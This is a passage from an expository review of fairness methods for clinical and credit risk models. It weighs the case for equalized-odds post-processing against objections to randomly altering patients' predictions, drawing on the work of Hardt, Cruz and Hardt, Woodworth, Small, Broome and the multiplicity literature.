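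Pleiss and colleagues found it impossible to equalise the generalised false positive rate between Black and white defendants while keeping the scores calibrated, because even giving every white defendant the base rate would have left white defendants with the lower rate. They concluded that the most useful change would be a better model for Black defendants, built with more data or more informative features. Clinical models could have the same problem when their predictions are only slightly better than the base rate, which leaves little room to make the better-served group's scores worse.

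### Objections to the algorithm

Pleiss and colleagues raised two objections to their own method. It equalises the chosen measure of error only by making predictions worse for one group, and the worse predictions all go to randomly selected members of that group, so two patients with identical records can receive very different estimates. They expected most practitioners to object to random selection in settings such as health care.

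As long as the scores must stay calibrated and the worse-served group's model cannot improve, the loss to the better-served group is unavoidable. In the example, a false negative rate of 0.45 corresponds to a single point on A's line, so any calibrated score for A with that rate also has a false positive rate of 0.1125, however the hospital produces it. Pleiss and colleagues used this to prove that no method satisfying both conditions has lower error rates than theirs. Changing how the hospital chooses whose estimates to withhold can only distribute the same total loss differently.

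The hospital could share the loss differently, without a random draw, by reporting the same average risk for everyone in A whose score falls within a middle band, such as 5% to 40%. That average would be correct for the band as a whole, so the scores would stay calibrated, and the hospital could widen the band until A's false negative rate reached B's. Patients with a 90% risk would keep their estimates unless the band had to stretch that far. Total error would be the same as with the random version, but the loss would fall mainly on patients about whom the model was less certain.

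Pleiss and colleagues suggested that practitioners may do better to choose either calibration or equal error rates than to pursue a weakened form of both. Elzayn and Goldin give a more general account of what the compromise costs. For any score that is calibrated over all patients together, they prove that

(calibration gap between groups) + (gap in average scores between groups) = (mean squared error) × (difference in group make-up between ill and healthy patients)

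The gap in average scores compares patients with the same outcome, and each part of the sum is weighted according to how many patients it covers. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between a patient's score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if healthy. The difference in group make-up depends only on the patients, so the total gap can shrink only if the model becomes more accurate, and withholding estimates makes it less accurate.

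With equal numbers of patients in A and B, the total in the example rises by an eighth, even though the false negative gap disappears and the false positive gap narrows. It rises because it counts a higher score for B as positive and a lower one as negative. Before the correction, B's ill patients scored too low relative to A's and B's healthy patients scored too high, and the two partly cancelled. Counting this way may suit a court, where a high score is always bad for the defendant. In a hospital, both errors disadvantage group B, so a larger total does not by itself show that B is worse off. Elzayn and Goldin say that this cancelling is a matter of arithmetic and does not imply ethical approval.

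They also ran a set of fairness methods, including the calibrated algorithm in AIF360, on four non-medical datasets. Methods that reduced one kind of gap tended to enlarge another and to lower accuracy. *Where to Intervene?* (Angelozzi and Arcolezi, 2026), a wider benchmark, used two income datasets, the COMPAS data, and a simulated dataset, and trained most of its models on synthetic records designed to protect privacy. Of three post-processing methods, the calibrated one was the most variable, and its effect on the gaps depended on the dataset and the measure. The ordinary equalized odds method was among the most reliable. A hospital can't use either comparison to predict how the calibrated version would perform on patient data.

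Anyone who wants to try the calibrated version may also struggle to find out what the software does. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, searched the online documentation of several fairness libraries. For AIF360's calibrated version, they found no description of the overall approach and no statement of whether it handles more than two groups or guarantees fairness.

### If base rates can change

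The impossibility theorem assumes that each group's base rate is fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) drops that assumption and studies people who choose their outcome partly in response to how an institution will classify them, as taxpayers do when they decide whether to comply with the law.

The design has two steps. The institution first uses randomised post-processing to give both groups the same true and false positive rates. It then adjusts the stakes, meaning how much a person gains from a favourable decision, separately for each group until the same share of each group complies, which makes their base rates equal. A favourable decision is then equally likely to be correct in both groups, a condition called predictive parity. In one example, 50% of one group and 16% of the other would comply without any incentive. Offering a reward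 only to the second group raises its compliance to 50%.

The conflict disappears because people who receive the same decision now face different consequences depending on their group. Penn and Patty prove that this difference is unavoidable whenever complying is uniformly more burdensome for one group. They use the design to prove that a solution exists and do not recommend it for any particular use. For example, the false positive rate in their proof is one half in both groups.

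Penn and Patty say that their model does not fit medical diagnoses, because the outcome is already settled when the algorithm makes its prediction. A patient whose circulation is about to fail cannot choose a different outcome to get a better classification. For a clinical risk score, the base rates stay different, and the two groups' lines still meet only at perfect prediction.

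## The case for post-processing when equal error rates are the goal

A hospital that prefers equal error rates to calibrated scores can equalise the error rates by changing the data, the training or the model's output. Defenders of post-processing argue that if the score is already good, changing the data or the training works no better than correcting the output.

### What a good score already contains

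The theoretical argument starts from a Bayes optimal score, which gives each patient's true probability of being ill given everything in the record, including the patient's group. Hardt and colleagues prove by substitution that no equalized odds rule does better than the best one derived from this score.

Any rule that equalises the error rates, however much of the record it uses, can be replaced by one that uses only the ideal score, the group and a random draw. For each new patient, the new rule picks a random patient from the same group with the same ideal score, and gives the new patient the prediction that the original rule would give the one it picked. Both patients are equally likely to be ill, whatever else differs between their records, so each group's error rates stay the same, although an individual patient's prediction may change.

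Because no real model produces the ideal score, Hardt and colleagues also put a limit on the loss from correcting an imperfect one:

expected loss after correction ≤ lowest expected loss of any equalized odds rule + 2√2 × d

Here d is the distance between the real score and the ideal one. It is the largest difference between the shares of patients that the two scores put above the same threshold, over all thresholds and all four sets of patients (the ill and the healthy in each group). The two scores can disagree about individual patients even when d is small, because d depends only on these shares.

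If every error counts as a loss of 1, a d of one percentage point allows up to 2.8 extra errors per 100 patients. A d of five points allows up to 14, more than the 12 per 100 that the model in the earlier example made for group A before any correction. These are worst cases, and the actual loss may be much smaller, but the bound is reassuring only when the score is very close to ideal. A hospital also can't calculate d, because nobody knows the ideal score.

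Hardt and colleagues cautioned that the corrected rule can be poor, or much worse than the uncorrected model, even when it is nearly the best available under equalized odds. They advised using the correction only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

### Who pays for a poor model

Hardt and colleagues claimed that equalized odds creates an incentive to serve every group well. This incentive exists because the worst-served group sets the level of performance for all the others.

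Suppose groups A and B have the same error rates as in the earlier example, but A has 1,000 patients and B only 100. Without a correction, making the model as good for B as for A cuts the weighted cost of B's errors from 56 to 28, which may not justify collecting the new data. If the hospital has to equalise the odds, the same improvement also lets A keep its original predictions, which cuts the cost of A's errors from 560 to 280. The total reduction is then 308, eleven times as large. Hardt and colleagues write that the correction shifts the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

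This argument fits a bank better than a hospital. A bank loses profit when it has to lend less accurately. When a hospital makes its predictions less accurate, patients in group A are harmed first, and the hospital is affected only indirectly, through wasted tests and late treatment. A hospital that bought its model can't rebuild it, and the vendor has no reason to unless the contract passes on the cost. The incentive to improve the model also disappears if the hospital is free to drop the correction.

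Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate what equalizing error rates would cost a lender. The outcome was whether a person fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months, and the groups were Asian, white, Hispanic and Black borrowers. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the chance of default was below 18%, which made a bad loan about 4.6 times as costly as turning away a good borrower. They calculated the best thresholds under five rules.

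| Rule for approving loans | Share of maximum profit |
| --- | --- |
| Separate thresholds by race, set only for profit | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

The lender lost nearly three times as much profit under equalized odds as under equal opportunity. The score predicted default most accurately for white borrowers, and the lender can use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity but not under equalized odds. The lender also became more cautious under equalized odds, so borrowers of every race who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

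These results were calculated from past scores and default rates, and no lender used the rules. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it is more common, which makes the criteria easier to tell apart. They compared fairness criteria under a single method, so the results don't show whether retraining would have preserved more profit.

### Correcting a model without opening it

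Post-processing lets a hospital correct a model it can't retrain. Hardt and colleagues add that the correction needs only aggregate figures, so it can protect the privacy of individual records.

Other methods depend more on the type of model. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, a study of treatment for opioid addiction, tried three corrections on four kinds of model. The training-time method could not be used on the neural network because it relies on reweighting individual patients. The threshold correction ran on all four, but it worked badly on the neural network and often closed gaps by worsening error rates. In *Identifying and mitigating algorithmic bias in the safety net*, Mackin, Major and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of an asthma model and a readmission model at New York City's public hospitals, and they offer the approach to other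 hospitals with few resources.

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that someone correcting a black-box model can measure the uncertainty from the correction and its random draws, but not the uncertainty from how the developer chose and fitted the model. A hospital may therefore know the corrected error rates on past patients without knowing how much those rates would change if the vendor refitted the model.

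Clinical researchers have mostly chosen methods other than post-processing. According to *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, 176 of the 267 papers that tried to reduce bias intervened during training, 96 changed the data and 31 used post-processing. Some papers used more than one method.

### A test on 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2024), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested hundreds of papers' claims to have improved on this simple method, which many researchers had assumed must be inferior. They argued that earlier comparisons contained two mistakes.

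Comparisons of post-processing with other methods have made two mistakes. First, researchers usually made post-processing close the gap in error rates completely but let the other methods leave part of it open. Closing the last few points of a gap can reduce accuracy substantially, so the other methods looked more accurate. Second, the comparisons started from different models. A new method that begins with better risk scores may perform better for that reason alone, even if its way of achieving fairness is no better.

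Cruz and Hardt addressed the second problem with a step they call unprocessing. They take a model trained to be fair, keep its scores, and reset each group's threshold to maximize accuracy alone. This roughly recovers the model the developers would have had without the fairness constraint, and anyone can then post-process its scores to reach a chosen gap in error rates between groups.

Suppose one model is 85% accurate with a 15-point error-rate gap between groups, and another, trained to be fair, is 82% accurate with a 5-point gap, so neither is clearly better. If unprocessing raises the fair model's accuracy only to 83%, its scores are less informative than the first model's. Cruz and Hardt would expect the first model to be at least 82% accurate after post-processing to a 5-point gap.

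Their main experiment used five prediction tasks from the 2018 American Community Survey: income, commuting time, public health insurance, moving house and employment. The datasets had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records, and the groups were the four largest racial categories. They compared 20 training procedures: four standard kinds of model, and 16 combinations of a model with a fairness method that acts on the data or during training. They ran each procedure with 50 random settings, which produced 1,000 models per task. They repeated all five tasks with only Black and white people and ran one more experiment on a medical survey, for a total of 11,000 models.

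For each dataset, the researchers unprocessed all 1,000 models on validation data and picked the most accurate, without considering fairness. They defined the gap as the largest difference between any two groups in either the true or the false positive rate. They then post-processed the chosen model to meet each limit on this gap, in steps of one percentage point, and compared the results with all 1,000 original models on separate test data. At every limit on every dataset, the post-processed model matched or beat all the others, within 95% confidence intervals. Solving for the thresholds usually took a few seconds, while one of the strongest training-time methods took about ten times as long to fit as the plain model.

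The result is less useful to a hospital that has bought a single model. Cruz and Hardt post-processed the best of 1,000 models, and in three of the five main census tasks that model came from a fairness method. They think the method happened to find more accurate scores. A hospital that can't retrain its model is limited to the scores it was sold. If those are mediocre, retraining may well give better results than post-processing, because the theorem and the experiment both support correcting scores that are already close to the best available.

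The medical experiment used the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, which asks American households about their health care. The task was to predict who would have ten or more visits, hospital stays or home care visits in a year, and the groups were Hispanic, non-Hispanic white and non-white. Post-processing again matched or beat the alternatives, but the confidence intervals were the widest in the study, which Cruz and Hardt attribute to the smaller sample of 49,075 records. The outcome also counts only care that people received, so a group with poor access to doctors will look healthier than it is, a weakness Obermeyer and colleagues found in medical spending.

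Papers still make comparisons that unprocessing could clarify. In *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025), a training-time method was 83.3% accurate on an income dataset and post-processing was 80.3% accurate, with almost the same gap left between men and women. The training-time method may be better at achieving fairness, or it may have learned better scores. Unprocessing it and then correcting its scores would show which is true.

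### Allowing a chosen gap

To compare methods fairly, Cruz and Hardt also needed a version of post-processing that only partly closes the gap in error rates between groups. In this relaxed version, the true positive rates of any two groups may differ by at most r, and so may their false positive rates. Setting r to 0 gives the strict version. The relaxed problem is still a linear program, which their open-source package, error-parity, solves.

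Allowing a small gap between the groups' error rates can make a large difference. In the earlier example, where a missed case counted as much as five false alarms, strict equalized odds moved group A to B's true positive rate of 60% and false positive rate of 20%. If the hospital allows a gap of 10 points, the best solution still leaves B's predictions unchanged, but A's true positive rate falls only to 70% and its false positive rate stays at 10%.

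| Permitted gap | A's true positive rate | A's false positive rate | Predictions changed in A, of 1,000 | Weighted cost in A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 60% | 20% | about 177 | 560 |
| 10 points | 70% | 10% | about 42 | 380 |
| 20 points (no correction) | 80% | 10% | 0 | 280 |

The rule with a 10-point gap still relies on chance because this hospital has only the flags. With full scores, allowing some gap can remove the random draw. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a 5-point gap is enough to let each group use the best points on its own curve. A hospital that dislikes random changes could look for the smallest gap that makes them unnecessary, but someone would have to justify that gap to the patients it disadvantages.

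### When correcting a model fails

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, constructed cases where post-processing does much worse than training a fair model from the start. In a medical version of their main example, half of all patients are ill. The patients belong to two groups, and 95% of one group is ill while 95% of the other is healthy. A single laboratory test is right 90% of the time in both groups.

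A model trained to make as few errors as possible will ignore the test and flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, because group membership is the better predictor. If a hospital then tries to equalise the odds by adjusting these flags, it has no information about a patient beyond their group. The only rules it can derive that satisfy equalized odds flag every patient with the same probability, and they are wrong half the time. A rule that followed the test would also satisfy equalized odds and be wrong 10% of the time.

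The failure comes from using the flag without the underlying risk. In the first group, the risk is about 99% after a positive test and 68% after a negative one. In the second group, it is 32% and under 1%. With these risks, a hospital could recover the test result exactly by setting a threshold of 80% for the first group and 20% for the second. The example is therefore a strong reason to ask vendors for scores. It does not contradict the theorem of Hardt and colleagues, which assumes a good score.

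Scores can also fail if the model is too simple. Woodworth and colleagues showed that a linear model limited to a few inputs can use the patient's group and leave out the test result, even when it is trained to give accurate probabilities. The limit is realistic, since many bedside risk scores use only a handful of variables, but the near-perfect link between group and illness in their example is not.

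Woodworth and colleagues concluded that developers have to consider fairness during training, but they still proposed post-processing afterward, with half of the data used for training under an approximate fairness constraint and the other half for post-processing. They included the second step because a complex model can look fair on its training data but be unfair on new patients. Post-processing sets only a few probabilities, so its fairness guarantee does not weaken as the model becomes more complex. Woodworth and colleagues also showed that the training step is computationally intractable for most useful kinds of model, so developers would have to approximate it.

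Cruz and Hardt found no such failure among their 11,000 models. They explain that gradient boosting, which produced all of their most accurate models on the census tasks, probably comes close to the ideal score on data in tables. They did not test images or free text, so the result may not extend to a model that reads X-rays or doctors' notes.

### Tests since 2025

Recent benchmarks give the method partial support. In the benchmark by Angelozzi and Arcolezi, post-processing reduced group gaps more reliably than changing the data or the training. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) tested training for fairness and then post-processing, a combination similar to the one Woodworth and colleagues proposed, on an education dataset and a census income dataset. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone, so the extra training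 step added little. Neither benchmark used clinical records.

*Rethinking Pareto Frontier* (Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a better trade-off from retraining a network's last layer with a separate constant for each group, and proves that this method improves on existing baselines. For a yes-or-no prediction, adding a constant to a group's scores is equivalent to moving that group's threshold, so part of the method is close to what Cruz and Hardt recommend. Retraining the layer requires access to the network, which a hospital with a closed model doesn't have.

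Another limitation of post-processing is that it improves decisions without changing the scores behind them. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark of fairness methods, found that error-parity performed much worse when methods were compared on their scores instead of their yes-or-no outputs. This matters wherever doctors read the risk score itself.

*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) shows what can go wrong in ordinary use. Narla applied Fairlearn's tool to eight evaluations, one based on the same medical survey that Cruz and Hardt used. In that evaluation, the gap in error rates was already small. The equalized odds correction narrowed it slightly for logistic regression (from 3.4 to 3.0 points) and gradient boosting (5.6 to 3.9), but widened it for a random forest (5.3 to 7.1).

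Narla chose the thresholds on the same records that trained the models, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. A random forest fits its training records almost perfectly, so thresholds chosen on them work poorly for new patients. In a check using demographic parity, choosing the thresholds on held-out records reduced the random forest's gap on the medical survey from 8.6 to 3.7 points, while Narla's procedure increased it to 25.3. Cruz and Hardt chose their thresholds on separate validation data, and a hospital should do the same.

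The medical survey models also lost between 7 and 13 percentage points of accuracy in Narla's tests, but this loss does not isolate the effect of the fairness correction. The uncorrected models used a default threshold, while the corrected ones were optimized for balanced accuracy, and Narla did not test an uncorrected model optimized the same way. Unprocessing the models for balanced accuracy would have supplied that comparison.

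Cruz and Hardt's claim is only about how best to equalise error rates once someone has decided to do so. They write that their work adds nothing new on whether to equalise them, and they cite researchers who would use error rates only as a diagnostic and others who reject the goal altogether.

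## The objection that a random change has no clinical reason

The case for post-processing rests on averages over groups. A patient gets a single prediction, however, and may want to know the reason for it. Critics object that a prediction that comes from a random draw has no such reason, and the objection follows directly from the way Hardt and colleagues defined a derived predictor. With Ỹ for the corrected prediction, R for the old flag or score, A for the group and X for everything else in the patient's record, their definition means that

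Pr(Ỹ = 1 | X = x, R = r, A = a) = Pr(Ỹ = 1 | R = r, A = a), for every x

Once the original prediction and the patient's group are known, the rest of the record gives no further information about the corrected prediction, so a doctor would not find the cause of a reversal in it. Among flagged patients in one group, those who keep the flag and those who lose it have, on average, the same age, blood results and chance of being ill.

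### One patient whose flag disappears

In the example of groups A and B, the model flags 240 of A's 1,000 patients, 160 of whom are ill, and the correction removes each of these flags with a probability of 2/7. Suppose a woman who is ill loses her flag. Her doctor could truthfully tell her that the model had flagged her, that two thirds of the patients it flags in her group are ill, and that the hospital then removed her flag at random. If she asked why the hospital removed flags at random, the doctor could explain that the model makes more mistakes about group B and that the hospital wanted the same error rates for both groups. This would explain the policy, but not why she lost her flag when five in seven flagged patients in her group kept theirs. The doctor could not claim that her risk was lower than theirs.

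This conversation assumes that the doctor knows about the original flag. If the software shows only the corrected prediction, the doctor sees an unflagged patient. After the correction, 80 of the 720 unflagged patients in group A (11%) are ill, so a doctor who sent her home would be interpreting the displayed prediction correctly. But the model had originally put her among patients of whom 67% are ill.

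If the software shows doctors both the original prediction and the randomly changed one, the correction stops working. The random change carries no information about illness, so a doctor has no medical reason to prefer the changed prediction, and a sensible doctor would always act on the original. Group A's error rates would then return to their original values. To equalise error rates in doctors' decisions, the hospital has to hide the original prediction from them or forbid them to use it. That seems harder to defend to a patient than the random change itself.

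Randomised trials also leave a patient's treatment to chance, but in a trial doctors do not know which treatment is better, and the patient has agreed to take part. Here the hospital knows that the original flag is more accurate for group A, because the correction doubles both kinds of error there. A patient in A who understood this would have no selfish reason to consent, and little altruistic reason, because nobody in B gets a better prediction. The hospital could appeal only to the incentive argument, that equal error rates will push it to improve the model for B later. If it let patients refuse, those who did would keep their original predictions, and the groups' error rates would become unequal again.

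Documentation raises a similar difficulty. If the record holds only the corrected prediction, the next doctor to read it will take the missing flag as evidence about the patient. If it also holds the original flag and the result of the draw, it will show that the hospital discarded a correct warning for about 46 ill patients in every 1,000 in group A. With an ordinary missed case, a reviewer can ask which measurement caused the model's error and whether a doctor should have noticed.

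It is also unclear who would answer for the harm. The developer's model was right about this patient, and her doctor may never have seen the model's original flag. That leaves whoever approved the flip probabilities. A hospital that uses the method should probably name that person in advance, since it can predict how many patients will be affected, though not which ones.

Patients flagged by the random change, nearly all of them healthy, face a milder version of the same problem. A doctor who checks such a patient's record for the cause of the alert will find none, and may order tests to keep looking.

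### Scoring the same patient again

A flagged patient in group A has a 5/7 chance of keeping the flag on each run. The chance that two independent runs disagree is

2 × 5/7 × 2/7 = 20/49, or about 41%

For an unflagged patient in group A, the chance that two runs give different answers is 2 × 1/7 × 6/7 = 12/49, or about 24%. A second run would change the answer for about 284 of the 1,000 patients in group A and for none in group B. Even *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), which argues for randomised methods, lists inconsistent decisions about the same person among their practical limitations.

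Storing one random number per patient removes the disagreement when the hospital scores each patient once. It works badly for models that score patients continuously, such as the intensive-care model that Hoche and colleagues describe, which makes a new estimate every five minutes. If a ward applied group A's probabilities to such a model with a new draw at each estimate, a healthy patient whom the model never flagged would still have an 84% chance of at least one random alarm within an hour. An ill patient flagged every time would have only a 2% chance of losing three flags in a row. The correction would add many false alarms and suppress very few true ones, so the error rates over a patient's stay would be far from the intended ones.

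If one random number were instead stored for each patient's whole stay, two in seven would never set off an alarm, however ill they became, and one in seven would set it off at every estimate. The alarm would depend on the model only for the other four in seven.

### Similar scores, different odds

The patient might also compare herself with other patients. Individual fairness is the basis of the criticism by Small and colleagues, in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*. They applied the randomised threshold to the credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used. Equalised odds required these rules:

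| Group | Refused below | Approved from | Chance of a loan in between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Black | 23.5 | 85 | 97.2% |
| Asian | 35.5 | 49 | 72.8% |
| Hispanic | 30 | 30 | no draw |

A white applicant with a score of 49.5 has the same 50% chance of a loan as one with a score of 25, although applicants at 25 are 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant at 24.5 has no chance, although the risk of default there is only 1.03 times the risk at 25. No white applicant can have a 97.2% chance, and no Black applicant can have a 50% chance. Small and colleagues regard this difference between the groups as a separate kind of unfairness. They propose a criterion, equalised individual odds, which requires that any chance open to one group at some score is also open to every other group at some score.

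To make "similar treatment" exact, they limit how fast a person's chance may change with the score:

|chance at r₁ − chance at r₂| ≤ L × |r₁ − r₂|

L is the Lipschitz constant, and a smaller L means gentler changes. The randomised threshold violates the condition for every L, because two scores on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close while their chances still differ by 50 percentage points.

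Their remedy replaces the flat band with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower threshold to 1 at the upper one. In the simplest version, the curve is two straight lines. If the band runs from t₀ to t₁, the lines meet at the score t₀ + (1 − p)(t₁ − t₀), where the chance equals p. This keeps the average chance across the band at p, as in the flat version. A search then finds the thresholds and the p that equalise the error rates. For white applicants, the band ran from 9.5 to 52, with p = 0.348. Applicants at 24.5 and 25 then have almost the same chance, about 19%, and applicants at 49.5 have a chance of 89%.

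Small and colleagues tried four curves of increasing smoothness. In each racial group, accuracy stayed within 0.02 percentage points of its level with the flat band. The gap in error rates stayed close to zero, compared with 0.28 under thresholds chosen only for accuracy. The results were similar for the COMPAS reoffending scores, with four groups defined by race and sex. In that data, the flat band gave every white man with a score between 24 and 41 an 11.6% chance of a high-risk label, although those near the top of the band were almost twice as likely to reoffend as those near the bottom.

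This is an improvement for a hospital that has scores, because a patient the model is nearly sure about becomes much less likely to lose a flag. But for some groups the smooth curves expose more of the score range to chance. The band for white applicants was 25 points wide in the flat version and between 42.5 and 67.5 points wide in the smooth ones. Small and colleagues leave for future work the search for curves that expose the fewest people to chance. Their criterion of individual odds also fails for Hispanic applicants, who keep a single threshold and so have a chance of either 0 or 1. And they don't count people in different groups as similar, so the criterion does not protect two patients whose records differ only in group.

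A hospital that receives only flags cannot use the remedy, because it has no scores with which to raise a patient's chance of a flag gradually. Even with scores, a patient who had an 89% chance of a flag but didn't get one is owed an explanation that the doctor still cannot give.

*AI-Driven Healthcare* (2024), a review of fairness methods, uses organ allocation to show that the burden of adjusting a group's results falls mostly on people near the decision boundary. The version of post-processing that uses only flags spreads this burden across clear and doubtful cases alike.

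Individual fairness can also be a reason to use chance. A fixed threshold breaks the limit on L too, and by a larger jump, because the chance of a flag goes from 0 to 100% at one score. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026), which studies people who adjust their data to get a better decision, found that switching from a deterministic classifier to a randomised one reduced its measure of unequal treatment from 3.16 to 0.56. The F1 score, which measures how well a classifier finds positive cases without false alarms, also fell, from 0.680 to 0.587. A hospital that cared only about individual fairness would therefore prefer some randomness to a fixed threshold, but the lower F1 score is a reason to consider other things too.

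### When a lottery is fair

The best defence of chance comes from the philosophy of lotteries. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, asked when fairness requires a random choice between candidates for a scarce good, and argued that a utilitarian approach cannot answer the question. His later work explains fairness through claims, where a person has a claim to a good if fairness requires that she have it, for instance because she needs or deserves it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to one of them overrides the other's claim. With a lottery, the loser has at least had a chance of getting the kidney, which Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction" of the claim. Saunders, in *The Equality of Lotteries*, similarly treats an equal chance as a substitute for an equal claim to the good.

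Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply two conditions from Broome to prediction models. Stronger claims should have a better chance, but they should not completely override weaker ones. If one patient has a 51% chance of surviving with a new kidney and another has 49%, always choosing the first would leave the second with nothing because of a difference of two percentage points. The model's estimates are also uncertain, so the difference may not be real. They also worry that if many institutions use the same model, the same people will be turned away everywhere. They note that medicine has already used lotteries to allocate COVID-19 treatments.

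Philosophers disagree about how much to rely on lotteries. Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery could give a medicine to someone who would otherwise lose a finger while someone else died without it. Jain and colleagues accept a version of this point and recommend a partial lottery, which gives some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and draws lots only among people near the cut-off. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that fairness in the outcome always takes priority over any fairness a lottery adds, so a lottery could only settle cases where the outcomes are equally fair. Broome himself thinks fairness can be outweighed. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), he holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five without tossing it.

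This defence fits diagnoses and safety alerts badly. A kidney given to one patient cannot go to another, but when the correction removes a flag from a patient in group A, nobody in group B receives it. Alerts do use limited staff time, but in the example the correction raises the number of flags in group A from 240 to 280, so it does not save staff time either.

The draw also breaks the condition that patients with stronger claims should have a better chance. Suppose a patient's claim to attention depends on how likely she is to be ill. Flagged patients in group A are ill 67% of the time and keep their flags with a probability of 71%, while flagged patients in group B are ill 43% of the time and always keep theirs. Group A's patients have a smaller chance despite their stronger claims, because the flip probabilities depend on the gap between the groups' error rates, not on need.

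Jain and colleagues exclude cases where claims are not comparative, such as criminal justice, where a court has to judge each defendant separately and randomising the verdict would be unfair. A diagnosis looks much more like a verdict than like the allocation of a kidney. Whether a patient has a disease does not depend on who else is in the clinic, and another patient's illness does not weaken her interest in finding out. Randomly changing the prediction makes it less informative. Before the correction, a flag in group A raises the probability of illness from the base rate of 20% to 67%, but afterwards it raises it to only 43%.

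Appealing to Broome raises a further difficulty. According to *Treating Broome Fairly*, he held that people with equal claims are treated perfectly fairly so long as they all get the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Equalised odds has the same feature, since a rule that flags nobody satisfies it. Any argument for giving patients accurate predictions must therefore rest on something other than fairness in this sense, and that argument counts against randomly reversing predictions.

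Random selection is a much better fit for a care-management programme with a fixed number of places, because patients compete for the places and a small difference in score is poor evidence of a difference in need. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated such a programme with a semi-synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had studied. Each simulation drew 1,000 candidates, and patients qualified if they had at least a set number of chronic illnesses in the following year. With 250 places, the partial lottery gave about 188 to the patients with the highest predictions and allocated the rest by lottery among the next 125 patients.

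The lottery slightly reduced the share of places that went to qualified patients. When patients with two or more illnesses qualified, 86.9% of the 250 places went to qualified patients, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% when the hospital took the highest predictions. The largest loss among the main results was about two percentage points, in a setting with 500 places. In the simulations of strict ranking, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of the models sampled, depending on how the study generated the models, even though all the models performed about equally well. A lottery limited to the next 125 candidates would not help those who rank far below the cut-off.

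This supports a lottery near the cut-off, which differs somewhat from equalised odds post-processing. The simulated lottery ignored group membership and was meant to spread chances among people with similar claims. Post-processing randomises predictions only in the better-served groups, with probabilities that depend on how badly the model serves the others. The two could overlap if the hospital kept the random band narrow, let the chance rise with the score as Small and colleagues suggest, and checked that no patients with obvious need were in the draw. The hospital would still have to explain why two patients with the same risk had different chances because of their group. It could do so where the score understates one group's need, as it did for Black patients in the care-management case, but correcting the score would then be the more direct solution.

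### Equally good models also disagree

Defenders of random changes can also reply that a fixed prediction is more arbitrary than it looks. Developers often train a neural network from a random starting point, and a different starting point would have produced a different model with about the same accuracy. That model might have given the same patient a different prediction, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

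Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how often equally accurate models disagree on medical images. They trained 1,500 models on blood cells, abdominal CT scans, breast ultrasounds, retinal scans and X-rays, in sets of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. In their main comparison, a statistical test found no significant difference in accuracy between models in the same set, except for two models in one set. Yet the share of images on which the models did not all agree ranged from 1.2% in one set for blood cells to 50% in one for breast ultrasound. A patient with one of the disputed ultrasounds would get a result that depended partly on the random starting weights, without being told.

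Fairness interventions can make predictions more arbitrary. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, applied fairness methods to models that differed only in their random seed. On a task that predicted students' performance, the uncorrected models mostly agreed. After a fairness intervention, about half the students still had consistent predictions, but for 20% the result was comparable to a coin flip. On Brazilian college entrance exams, the interventions cut the average gap in error rates from 0.28 to 0.04 and lowered accuracy by only one point, so the usual measures did not reveal the new instability.

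A fairness constraint can have this effect because it may rule out the single best model and leave several tied. In a small example from the same paper, one threshold gives the fewest errors, but its gap between groups is too large. When the gap is limited, two quite different thresholds are equally good, and the choice between them is arbitrary. A hospital that avoids the random draw by retraining its model may therefore still leave some patients' results to chance, only less visibly. The effect isn't universal. One of the methods, which adjusts a finished model's output, produced models that agreed on 90% of the cases.

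The reply has force against anyone who thinks that a fixed threshold always gives a patient a good reason, but it is a weaker defence of the reversals in group A. Replacing one equally good model with another does not lower expected accuracy, whereas the correction lowers group A's accuracy from 88% to 76%. Lockfisch and colleagues also found that models disagreed mostly on images that they often got wrong, so the arbitrary choice of model mainly affects doubtful cases. This is not true of a random draw that uses only the flags. Once a hospital has chosen a model, the model will give the same patient the same answer each time, and a doctor can at least point to the measurements that produced it.

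Researchers who study multiplicity mostly try to reduce it. Long and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 30 models, which brought the variation on the exam data back to the level of the uncorrected models and kept the fairness gains. Lockfisch and colleagues recommend running several models and referring a case to an expert when the models disagree too much. They also found that when larger networks were more accurate, they disagreed less. On breast ultrasound, a larger network raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1% and added nearly 13 points to the share of images on which all models agreed.

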